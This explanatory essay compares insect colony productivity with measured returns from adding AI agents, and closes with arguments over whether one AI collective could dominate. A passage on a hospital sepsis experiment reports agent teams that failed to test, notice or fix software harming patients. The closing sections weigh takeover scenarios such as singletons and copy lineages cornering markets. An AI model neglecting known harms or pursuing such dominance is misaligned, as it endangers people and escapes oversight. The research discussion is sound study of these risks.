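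In the most recent study, *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity* (2026), Kordić Evans, Clouston and colleagues put hives on electronic scales during four periods of bloom. They measured a colony's strength by the number of frames its bees covered, and split each sample at the median into strong and weak colonies.

| Bloom | Colonies analysed | Weight gained per frame of bees, strong relative to weak |
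|---|---|---|
| Almond, California, 2023 | 20 | 2.63 times |
| Almond, California, 2024 | 16 | 2.19 times |
| Robinia, Italy, 2025 | 10 | 1.19 times |
| Sweet chestnut, Italy, 2025 | The same 10 | 1.3 times |

These ratios come from small samples, and several researchers work for BeeHero, the company that made the scales. In the 2023 almond study, gain per frame was not significantly related to strength across all the colonies. In the Robinia study, two small colonies with new queens did better per frame than any of the others. Leaving them out raises the ratio from 1.19 to 1.91, but the researchers singled them out only after seeing their results.

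Strong colonies can gain more weight per frame of bees even if each bee collects no more food, because weight gain is what remains after the colony has fed and warmed itself. If every frame of bees brings in the same amount, and every colony uses 3 kg of food to keep its nest warm over the period, a colony with more frames uses less of it per frame and so gains more.

| | Income per frame | Gain per frame, 6 frames | Gain per frame, 12 frames | Ratio |
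|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich summer bloom | 2 kg | 1.5 kg | 1.75 kg | 1.17 |
| Poor late-winter bloom | 0.75 kg | 0.25 kg | 0.5 kg | 2.0 |

The invented figures resemble the real ones, which show a small advantage for larger colonies in the Italian spring and summer and a large one in the cold Californian almond season. Kordić Evans and colleagues also suggest that the energy used for heating explains the difference between seasons. Jeanne and colleagues count keeping the nest warm as part of a colony's output. By that definition the two colonies in the example are equally efficient, though the larger one leaves the beekeeper more honey per bee.

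Farrar's old honey records fit the same idea. Kordić Evans and colleagues give his figures for intermediate sizes, from which one can work out what each additional 15,000 bees contributed:

| Bees | Honey per bee | Total honey | Added by the last 15,000 bees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30,000 | 1.38 | 2.76 | 1.76 |
| 45,000 | 1.48 | 4.44 | 1.68 |
| 60,000 | 1.54 | 6.16 | 1.72 |

After the first 15,000 bees, each further 15,000 adds about the same amount, roughly 1.7. The average per 15,000 bees keeps rising only because the colony spreads a fixed overhead over more bees, and it can never exceed that figure. Growth therefore raises the average a lot in small colonies but very little in big ones.

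In three of the four bloom periods, the gain per frame also stopped rising among the strongest colonies. A fixed amount of upkeep per colony would produce this, and so would crowding, since foragers in a packed hive may wait longer for another bee to take their nectar. Kordić Evans and colleagues cite a Latvian study in which gains per bee did not level off, so local flowers and weather may affect the colony size at which levelling begins.

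## Measured gains from adding AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Bees added to a hive divide its work. AI developers often give extra agents the same problem instead and combine their answers through a vote or a debate. In other systems, the agents divide a large job, and each writes a different part of a program or searches different documents.

Returns should fall much sooner when agents repeat one another's work than when they divide a job. An extra voter helps only if it is right where others are wrong. If each agent answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three agents is right 78% of the time and the majority of eleven 92%. If they all make the same mistakes, eleven agents are right 70% of the time, the same as one agent. When agents divide a job, each does work that no other agent is doing, so total output can keep rising while there are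 parts left to assign. Losses come from parts that must wait for others and from fitting the parts together.

The early results concerned repeated attempts and were encouraging. The influential paper *More Agents Is All You Need* reported that a language model's performance rises with the number of agents. Later measurements contradict the rule of thumb that "more agents are better", which had become common by the time Google Research published *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*.

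### How much evidence thirty agents give

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how quickly repeated attempts become redundant. Their unit is the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would give as much evidence as the actual team. If the answers of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives

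effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The same arithmetic limits what wasps gain by pooling their food. Bertalanič and Fortuna let the correlation change with team size, as ρ = c·N^(−β), so that

effective team size = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The constant c sets how strong the correlation is, and β sets how fast it weakens as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective size grows more and more slowly, roughly as N^β / c. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team.

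For 30 agents with c = 0.85 and β = 0, the effective team size is 30 / (1 + 0.85 × 29), or about 1.2. With c = 0.33 and β = 0.25, it is 30 / (1 + 0.33 × 29 / 2.34), or about 5.9.

| c | β | 10 agents | 30 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.33 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 12 |
| 0.33 | 1 (invented) | 7.7 | 23 | 226 |

The constants in the top row come from debates over multiple-choice questions. Those in the middle row are rounded and come from mathematics problems that the agents worked on without seeing one another's answers. The experiments stopped at 30 agents, so the last column is an extrapolation.

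Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The questions were 724 difficult multiple-choice items (MMLU-Hard), 198 graduate-level science items (GPQA Diamond) and 1,017 word problems with numerical answers (GSM-Hard). Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In a debate, it first read what other agents had answered. One control group reread only their own previous answers. Another read a placebo, answers of similar length to unrelated questions. The fitted constants give these effective sizes for a team of 30:

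| What agents read before revising | MMLU-Hard | GPQA Diamond | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no revision) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Other agents' answers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Their own answers | 1.2 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 1.5 | 1.8 | 6.3 |

On the multiple-choice questions, copies of one model gave nearly the same answers before they had read each other's, so debate did not cause the redundancy. Debate did cause redundancy on the mathematics problems, where it raised agreement between agents from 0.51 to 0.78.

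Bertalanič and Fortuna explain this with a simple model of conformity. An agent that disagrees with the most common answer adopts it with probability α each time it reads a peer who gives that answer. If each agent reads k peers in each of τ rounds, the correlation becomes

ρ ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ)

where ρ₀ is the correlation before the debate. Six rounds with one peer should therefore have about the same effect as three rounds with two. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, both arrangements produced agreement of 0.56 to 0.61, and doubling kτ to 12 raised it to between 0.66 and 0.69. The size of the team does not appear in the formula, which is why debate leads to a ceiling.

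Debate also added little accuracy beyond what agents gained by rechecking their own answers. On GSM-Hard, accuracy rose from 10% to about 28% when agents rechecked their answers and to about 26% when they debated. The two methods were within five percentage points of each other on all three sets of questions. Much of the gain that people credit to debate probably comes from rechecking. A correct answer can win the vote even if few agents give it, because the wrong answers are spread over many different numbers.

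The formula predicts well within the range tested. When its constants were fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, it predicted the results for 7 to 30 agents with an average error of 5.5%, compared with 32% for a power law. With two other small models, its average errors were 6% and 12%.

The effective team sizes in the tables depend on how many different answers a team gives, whether or not they are right. Thirty agents that all give the correct answer have an effective team size of 1, and scattered wrong answers raise the figure. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked instead at whether agents were right and wrong on the same problems, even the agents on GSM-Hard that never saw a peer's answer reached a ceiling. The 5.9 is therefore probably too high. The formula also measures independent evidence rather than work done. Thirty agents that would all answer a question identically can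 still write thirty different parts of a program.

### Mixing models

Mixing different models is the most promising way to raise the ceiling. When Bertalanič and Fortuna combined Qwen with two other small models, Llama and Ministral, the ceiling (1/c) rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on MMLU-Hard and from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard. But β stayed near zero, so adding more agents running the same three models would soon stop helping again.

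Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two diverse agents can match or exceed sixteen identical ones. They tested voting and debate on seven benchmarks with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their theory, performance depends on the number of distinct lines of reasoning, and a repeated line adds nothing. If each distinct line uncovers 40% of the evidence still missing, two lines uncover 64% and four uncover 87%.

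The result depends on how the agents differ. Yang and colleagues also varied only the agents' personas, the characters they were instructed to adopt. On a set of school mathematics problems, two agents with different personas scored 87.3% by vote, and sixteen with the same persona scored 89.7%. On science questions, the scores were 81.8% and 84.9%. Different personas usually raised scores a little at equal team size, but not enough for two agents to match sixteen.

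Stronger models may be even more redundant as voters. Going from the 7-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen raised c from 0.85 to 0.96 on MMLU-Hard and from 0.57 to 0.77 on GSM-Hard, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.95 on GSM-Hard. This must be partly because stronger models are right more often, and right answers agree. These studies therefore apply fairly well to questions that today's best models usually get right. They are weaker evidence about problems at the edge of those models' ability, where answers may scatter as a small model's do on GSM-Hard.

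### A peak at four agents

Adding agents can also reduce total output. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), one to eight copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds. The agents spoke in turn, each reading everything said so far, and the first agent wrote the final answer. Adding agents did not help models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For models of 70 to 72 billion parameters, accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell as the number of agents grew, especially in logic and algebra.

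The amount of text the agents read grows roughly as the square of their number, because each turn involves reading every earlier message. Over three rounds, four agents take 12 turns and do 66 message readings in total (0 + 1 + 2 + ... + 11), while eight agents take 24 turns and do 276.

A long conversation can confuse a model however many agents take part, so Li and colleagues padded the shorter conversations with neutral text until all were equally long. The peak in scores remained. In abstract algebra, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.5% with four and 64.7% with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, each run three times, so the drop from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a larger drop in one reasoning subject, where its score fell 27 percentage points between one agent and eight. There is decent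 evidence that having too many agents in a discussion can harm reasoning, but little evidence that four is the best number.

### Splitting a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of multi-step task. The agents in a team worked separately, under a coordinator, in discussion with one another, or under a coordinator with some discussion. Every configuration had the same total allowance of reasoning steps, so each team member had fewer than an agent working alone.

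| Task | Success of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web search | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all tasks and teams was −0.3%. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. But making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see.

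Kim and colleagues estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the table, no team gained more than 6% when the single agent's success rate was above that threshold. Below it, gains ranged from 2% to 81% even for the best teams, so the threshold is more useful for deciding when to avoid a team than when to use one. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

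The study can't show how large teams perform, because no team in it had more than four agents and the number of agents had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.49). It also tests whether splitting a fixed budget helps, but developers who can afford it can give each new agent a full budget.

### Work that can't be divided

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, treat a team of agents like a network of computers. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the greatest possible speedup when a share p of a job can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence:

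speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

| Share that can run in parallel | Maximum speedup, 5 agents | Maximum speedup, unlimited agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |

These limits come from the job, so they apply even to agents that never make a mistake or send a message. They apply to a job of fixed size. More agents can be useful if a larger job has proportionally more independent parts.

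Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents coding jobs with 20 parts each, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. As the law predicts, jobs with mostly independent parts sped up most. The median speedup was 1.36 when the researchers assigned the parts in advance and 0.88 when the agents chose their own, so in the second case the typical team was slower than one agent.

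Self-organising agents overwrote one another's files and started on parts before the code they depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. Larger teams sent more messages and processed more text in total, but they were no faster. The one advantage of self-organisation was that faster agents could take over from slow ones. The median wait for the slowest agent fell from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds, which was too little to make up for the conflicts.

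### Two to eight programmers

Other experiments with small coding teams suggest that how a team divides its files matters more than its size. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a team given no guidance on how to split a complex project was fastest and cheapest but passed only 16.3% of the tests, fewer than agents working in sequence. A method that kept closely connected files with the same agent improved quality, time and cost.

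*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) put two, four or eight programming agents under one manager. In the paper's example of a project where eight did not help, the manager divided the work less carefully as the team grew. Results with four programming agents varied widely between projects. On chardet, the team passed 31.7% of the tests, compared with 3.5% for a single agent, but cost nearly three times as much and took more than four times as long. On another project, both the team and the single agent passed every test.

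*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) shows that the manager's trouble with eight programmers is avoidable. Its system made agents resolve each conflict as it arose, and the code kept improving as the maximum team size went from two to eight. Total cost rose from $199 to $429, and the work took about 13 hours at every size.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in web development, the amount of text processed per agent fell as teams grew to a certain size, then rose as they grew further. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, found that over a long series of tasks, a small team that remembers and reuses its experience can outperform a larger one.

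### Building whole programs

The best controlled evidence on recent systems comes from Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two later models to build entire programs without seeing the tests. In the NL2Repo benchmark, the agent works from a written specification. In ProgramBench, it also has a working copy of the target program, which it can run but not read. The agent either worked alone or could delegate to up to 20 subagents, in which case it typically started seven to ten.

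| Model and benchmark (30 random tasks each) | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

Subagents did not consistently make runs faster. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they cut the average run on NL2Repo from 27 to 19 minutes, but runs on ProgramBench still took about 40 minutes. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well as one with subagents.

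Marginal cost makes this clearer. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent passed 76.2% of the tests at $5.69 per task, or about seven cents per percentage point. Adding subagents cost another $12.63 per task and raised the pass rate by 1.2 points, or more than $10 per point. Some of that increase in cost per point comes from the remaining tests being harder, rather than from teamwork.

The differences in score are also uncertain. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about seven points on average, and more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from a single task.

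Subagents helped more on hard programs, and much of that help came from extra checking. On 16 hard tasks, they raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 points and nearly quadrupled the cost. Adding one sentence that told a single agent to explore the working copy before it started writing raised the score by 6.7 points and the cost by 50%. Without it, the single agent had been stopping as soon as its own tests passed.

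Lyu and colleagues conclude that newer models need subagents less, because the average gain on these hard tasks fell from 8.8 to 6.0 to 2.8 points over three generations. The evidence for this trend is mixed, since the median gain rose from 4.9 to 6.7 points before falling to 3.1, and the median gain on the ten hard programs in the random sample rose from 2.0 to 5.6 to 8.4.

The result also changed when the researchers did not let the agents stop. On three hard programs, a single agent worked for up to 20 hours, while teams usually worked for up to four hours. At equal cost, the team finished clearly ahead on one program, slightly ahead on another and behind on the third. A single agent tends to get stuck in a long session. One spent its first hour after a restart on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it passed no new tests. Clearing an agent's conversation every three hours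 sped up early progress and, from the same starting code, achieved about as much per dollar as adding a team. One advantage of subagents in very long jobs is therefore that each starts with an empty memory, which a single agent can imitate by clearing its conversation.

### From 8 agents to 1,024

In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger teams. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol six hours for each of the five hardest ProgramBench tasks, including pandoc, which converts documents between formats. The agents had no manager. Each announced what it would work on, wrote and checked the code, merged it into the shared version, and then chose what to work on next.

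| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Points gained per added agent | Tests passed, pandoc only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | – | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.20 | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | 0.24 | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 0.02 | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | – | 55.1% |

Total output kept rising, but each agent beyond the 32nd added only about a tenth as much as the earlier ones. On pandoc, the last 896 agents added 4.1 points, or less than 0.005 each. The gain from 1 agent to 128 is probably real. The later gains are less certain because they are smaller than the seven-point difference Lyu and colleagues found between repeated runs, although large teams may vary less from run to run.

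Larger teams were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour check, 32 agents at one hour and eight at an hour and a half. Sixteen times as many agents thus took about a third of the time. The comparison slightly understates what a large team can do, because Zhan and colleagues started one agent every 30 seconds, so only about 60 of the 128 were running after half an hour.

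Zhan and colleagues do not report costs. If cost is proportional to working time and every agent works until the deadline, the team of 128 cost more than a hundred times as much as the single agent and passed 1.5 times as many tests. That could still be worthwhile if meeting the deadline matters more than saving money.

The agents also changed how they worked as the team grew. In the team of 128, some chose reviewers who knew the relevant code and agreed on a standard procedure for merging. In the team of 1,024, several specialised in integrating other agents' work. Such changes may add output that a smaller team can't reach, as when insects hand over loads or divide tasks, but the experiment did not measure their effect separately.

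Outside software, the evidence is mostly demonstrations. OpenAI used a group of 10,000 agents to produce its Navier–Stokes proof, which shows that a team of that size can succeed at mathematics, but we don't know what a thousand would have achieved. Lyu and colleagues mention a similar case in software, in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler. For search, Kim and colleagues' small teams are the best controlled comparison here. Lyu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for its own multi-agent research system, in which the amount of text the agents process appears to explain 80% of the variation in performance. Adding agents may therefore help mainly because it is a convenient way to process more text.

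### Problems that no agent owns

A team of agents can finish its work and still miss a danger that a single agent would have noticed. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one Claude agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the job among eight programmers. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 already costs $1,445 on average.

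The teams' software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, recommending news without spreading misinformation, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other four models. How a model behaves alone, or on one job, therefore poorly predicts how a team of its copies will behave on another job.

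Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, to discover that it harmed patients, or to fix the problem if they did discover it. These agents were mostly keeping to their assigned tasks, whereas a paper wasp that works less in a larger group may be saving her strength.

The gap in the sepsis job averaged 24 points across the models. It fell to 18 after the researchers allowed for whether anyone had tested the system, to 17 after allowing for whether anyone had discovered the harm, and to 4 after allowing for attempts to fix it. Failure to act on known problems thus accounted for about half of the gap. However, the AI model that classified the agents' behaviour knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgement. In the news job, the same three behaviours consistently explained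 part of the gap for only one of the five models.

| Change to the team (sepsis job) | Change in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +13 (not significant) |
| Written safety specification | +15 |
| One agent responsible for safety | +26 |
| Specification and responsible agent | +32 |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The combination in the last row worked best. One programmer had the authority to change any file, and the manager wrote down the safety goals before dividing the work. This combination was also the most reliable remedy in the news job, though it closed only part of the gap for one model.

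This seems to conflict with the finding by Lyu and colleagues that teams ran more checks than single agents, but their main agent remained responsible for the finished program and could compare it with a working copy. In the sepsis teams, the manager could not edit the code and each programmer had one module, so nobody was clearly responsible for the whole program. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. They also tested only one team size in the two software jobs, so it is unclear whether the problem gets worse as a team grows from nine agents to hundreds.

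## Whether scale favours one large AI collective

In the experiment with up to 1,024 coding agents, each agent after the first few dozen added very little. Several writers nevertheless expect future AI collectives to gain from size, so that the largest absorbs or outcompetes the rest. Others expect many collectives to survive, because large ones are hard to coordinate or because smaller ones join forces against them.

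### The case for a single system

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called this end point a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A world republic, a dictatorship or a very powerful AI could all qualify. Bostrom thinks a singleton will more likely than not form eventually. One of his reasons is the historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and another is that whoever gains a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up. Neither reason requires large groups to produce more per member.

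Wei Dai's argument depends on returns to scale. Large companies can spread fixed costs over more output, yet they stop growing at some point. Dai's explanation in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) is that coordination costs rise faster than the number of people, largely because people want different things. Employees hide information, managers have to monitor them, and departments pursue their own interests. If all the workers were copies of one AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can) and loyal to the same person, most of these costs would disappear. Dai sees no reason why it wouldn't then be most efficient for one AGI to run the whole economy, and argues that a country that arranged this could out-compete others.

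Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, made a similar argument about software copies of human brains. An owner could save a copy when it was most alert, run it for an hour, delete it and start again from the saved state, which might raise productivity severalfold. Frequent replacement would also keep the copies' values from drifting apart. Only copies willing to face deletion would work this way, and Shulman calls groups of them superorganisms. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman compared these groups to social insects.

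In Shulman's account, even a modest advantage can be enough for one lineage of AI copies to take over a market. Suppose competition has raised the rent of a computer to $100 a day, which is what an ordinary copy earns on it. A lineage whose copies each earn $105 can pay $101 in rent, which the ordinary copies can't afford. Shulman adds that superorganisms could form a singleton by agreement, with joint inspection teams enforcing treaties between them.

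Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, modelled a milder form of centralisation. A firm has N local units, and its headquarters can process information from only K of them. Coordination multiplies the value of investment in those units by λ. The parameter α is the share of that value, before the multiplication, that a local manager could obtain without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

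λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 units and α = 0.2, coordination has to multiply value by 12 if headquarters can handle ten units, but only by 1.2 if it can handle all 100. AI raises that limit and turns local know-how into data that headquarters can use, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries. Their model compares two ways of owning a fixed set of units, so it can't show that a firm would keep gaining as it added units.

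### The case for many systems

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argues that parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and that finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. He also argues that even workers with identical values can coordinate badly. In both biology and human organisations, values align closely within a body or a team and much less closely across a species or a nation.

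Hanson also argues that if values become easier to share, groups that share them should become somewhat larger, but one group wouldn't necessarily cover the world. Contracts, trade and property rights can already secure many of the gains Shulman describes without a merger. Copies of a single template may also lose to specialists, because the template that is best on average may be worse at each job than the best template for that job.

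In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge concedes that AGIs might largely escape the coordination problems of human organisations, since they could exchange internal states directly at the speed of computers. But Millidge argues that the leading system has to be stronger than all its rivals together, and that the rivals can see the danger and form a coalition. The main evidence is multiplayer strategy games, in which alliances usually contain the leader. This evidence is weak, since players of such games communicate instantly and play only to win.

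Millidge's second argument comes from biology. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) gives the example of plankton, which remain diverse despite competing fiercely in nearly uniform water. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, which erodes its advantage.

### Dividing a collective in two

The exponent b gives a first test of whether merger pays. If a collective of N agents produces c·N^b, two collectives of half the size together produce

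2 × c × (N/2)^b = 2^(1−b) × c × N^b

| Exponent b | Two collectives of N/2, compared with one of N | Ten collectives of N/10, compared with one of N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 19% more | 78% more |
| 0.95 | 3.5% more | 12% more |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.1 | 7% less | 21% less |

We can't tell from the insect record which row to use. In the meta-analysis, the average exponent for the groups with large colonies is between 0.89 and 1.10, so splitting a colony into two equal halves could raise combined output by as much as 8% or lower it by as much as 7%.

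The table also leaves out costs that each collective must pay separately. At b = 0.75, splitting increases net output only if the duplicated cost is less than 19% of the original collective's output. Training a model is a very large fixed cost, but two collectives that rent the same model from its developer don't have to pay it twice.

The outputs of separate collectives must also add up, as the brood of separate colonies does. Two teams that separately write half of a program's features each have not produced a whole program, and two partial proofs may not combine into a complete one. For a single large job, one collective can be the better choice even if each extra agent adds little.

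The exponent bears on how many agents should work together, not on how many owners there should be. An owner with 10,000 agents and b = 0.75 can run them as ten separate teams of 1,000 and get the same 78% gain as ten rival companies. Bostrom's singleton can likewise contain many independent agents with goals of their own. An exponent below 1 therefore favours small teams but doesn't count against a single owner. An exponent above 1 doesn't require a single owner either, because companies can cooperate by contract. Competition law can also block an efficient merger.

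*Revising the Superorganism* describes the classic view that insect colonies, once formed, do not merge. Some termite colonies do merge, and in the model in *Sharing the cost?*, a fight between two colonies determines the make-up of the merged colony. Collectives of AI agents have no such barrier if their owners agree, since an owner can replace one set of agents with copies of another.

### What the larger group wins

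At b = 0.75, a group ten times larger still has 5.6 times the total output, and total output may decide a direct contest.

Biologists often analyse fights between groups with Lanchester's laws, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised for human armies. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* distinguishes two extremes. In a series of duels, spare members of the larger side wait for an opponent. In an open battle, several can attack one enemy together, and numbers count disproportionately. If the sides have L and S equally strong fighters, and each side's losses are proportional to the number of its enemies, then

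L² − S² = constant

Suppose 1,000 ants fight two groups of 500, one after the other. In an open battle, the 1,000 have 866 left after the first fight and 707 after the second. In duels, 500 survive the first fight and none the second. The two smaller groups lose the open battle because they arrive separately. If they arrived together, the sides would be equal.

Larger numbers also help in real contests between ants. *Propagule Pressure and Climate Contribute to the Displacement of Linepithema humile* describes an experiment in which the ant *Pachycondyla chinensis* drove more Argentine ants from their nests the more it outnumbered them, but also when it had settled first. *The Organization of Foraging in the Fire Ant, Solenopsis invicta* reports that a fire ant colony's territory in spring is proportional to the colony's size, though it also depends on the size and density of the neighbours.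 A larger colony therefore has no more land per worker, which may be one reason why winning border fights doesn't lead to one colony taking over everywhere.

The value of greater numbers depends on how the colonies compete. *Mechanistic Models of Conflict between Ant Colonies* (2018) models pavement ant workers as they travel to the border, where they call for help according to how many ants each side has there. A large colony could therefore lose part of its advantage if most of its workers are far away. *Dominance-discovery and discovery-exploitation trade-offs promote diversity in ant communities* simulates communities in which colonies with more recruits are more likely to seize large food items, but an ant that finds a very small item can carry it home by itself. Such trade-offs allow many species to coexist.

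Larger size can also be a disadvantage. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews contests between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups are more spread out, and spread-out groups are less likely to win. In the paper's model, this effect can cancel the whole advantage of numbers.

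Competition also affects how well a group's members work together. In 2007 Kern Reeve and Bert Hölldobler proposed a model in which members are in a tug-of-war with one another while their group competes with other groups. ASU News' *Study reveals insect 'supersociety'* reports that a superorganism ultimately emerges from the competition between groups. The model helps explain why the members of a colony cooperate so closely. It gives less support to the idea of a single winner, because a colony that eliminated every rival would also remove the pressure that made its members cooperate. Copies of an AI model would not need that pressure if their developer had already trained them to cooperate.

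The same arithmetic gives the size Millidge's coalition would need to be. If strength is proportional to total output and b = 0.75, a collective with ten times as many agents as each of its rivals is 5.6 times as strong as each, so six rivals together can beat it. This assumes that the six lose no output to coordinating with each other. If an alliance loses as much to coordination as a single collective of the same size, it needs ten members to match the large collective.

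In a market for computing power, unlike in a fight, what a collective can pay for one more chip depends on how much one more agent would add to its output. At b = 0.75, an extra agent adds 56% as much to a collective ten times larger, so the smaller collective can outbid the larger one. At b = 1.1, the larger one can pay 26% more. The market takeover Shulman describes therefore needs a better type of worker or an exponent b above 1. A collective with a large total output can still win if its owner is willing to buy chips at a loss to keep them from rivals.

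Growth follows a similar pattern. Suppose two collectives start with 10,000 and 1,000 agents, reinvest everything, and grow at a rate proportional to N^0.75. By the time the larger has reached 160,000 agents, the smaller has about 60,000. The gap has grown from 9,000 agents to 100,000, but the ratio of their sizes has fallen from 10 to 2.7. With an exponent of 1 the ratio would have stayed at 10, and above 1 it would have risen. Millidge similarly argues that competitors catch up with self-improving AI systems if returns diminish.

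### When agents become cheaper

When upkeep limits size, the growth equation for insect colonies gives a final size of (a/k)^(1/(1−b)), where a is income and k is the upkeep of each member. For AI, k is the cost of running an agent. In the invented example below, b is 0.75 and the world's computers can run a million agents.

| Cost of running an agent | Largest collective that pays its way | Number of such collectives the computers could run |
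|---|---|---|
| Today's price | 10,000 agents | 100 |
| Half | 160,000 agents | About 6 |
| A quarter | 2.56 million agents | Less than one |

If the price fell to a quarter of today's, upkeep would no longer prevent a single collective from using every computer, so a plateau measured at one price is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

The table assumes that the value of the output stays the same. If cheaper agents make their products cheaper, a falls along with k, and if both halve, the limit remains at 10,000. Cheaper computing also lets every collective grow, so it allows a single winner but doesn't favour any particular collective. It can't change limits that come from the job itself, such as parts that have to run in sequence.

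### Losses that insects and agents share

The insect losses bear on merger only if AI agents have them too, and only if dividing a collective would avoid them.

Egg-laying has no literal counterpart in AI collectives, since a developer can copy an agent at will. But eggs are also an ant colony's supply of future work, and a manager agent that can't define useful tasks fast enough would similarly leave other agents idle. Adding managers may help, as adding queens appeared to do in the Argentine ants. The experiment with 1,024 coding agents had no manager, so a shortage of managers can't explain why its returns fell.

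Conflict over reproduction is the cause least likely to apply to AI collectives. A paper wasp that might inherit the nest can gain offspring by holding back, whereas a copy of a model can't. If such conflict explains the steep decline in output per worker in paper wasps, that decline is a poor guide to AI teams. This supports Dai's claim that shared aims remove an important disadvantage of size. Shared aims don't remove every such disadvantage, since responsibility became diffuse in the hospital experiment even though the agents weren't rivals. Agents with different owners may also have conflicting aims.

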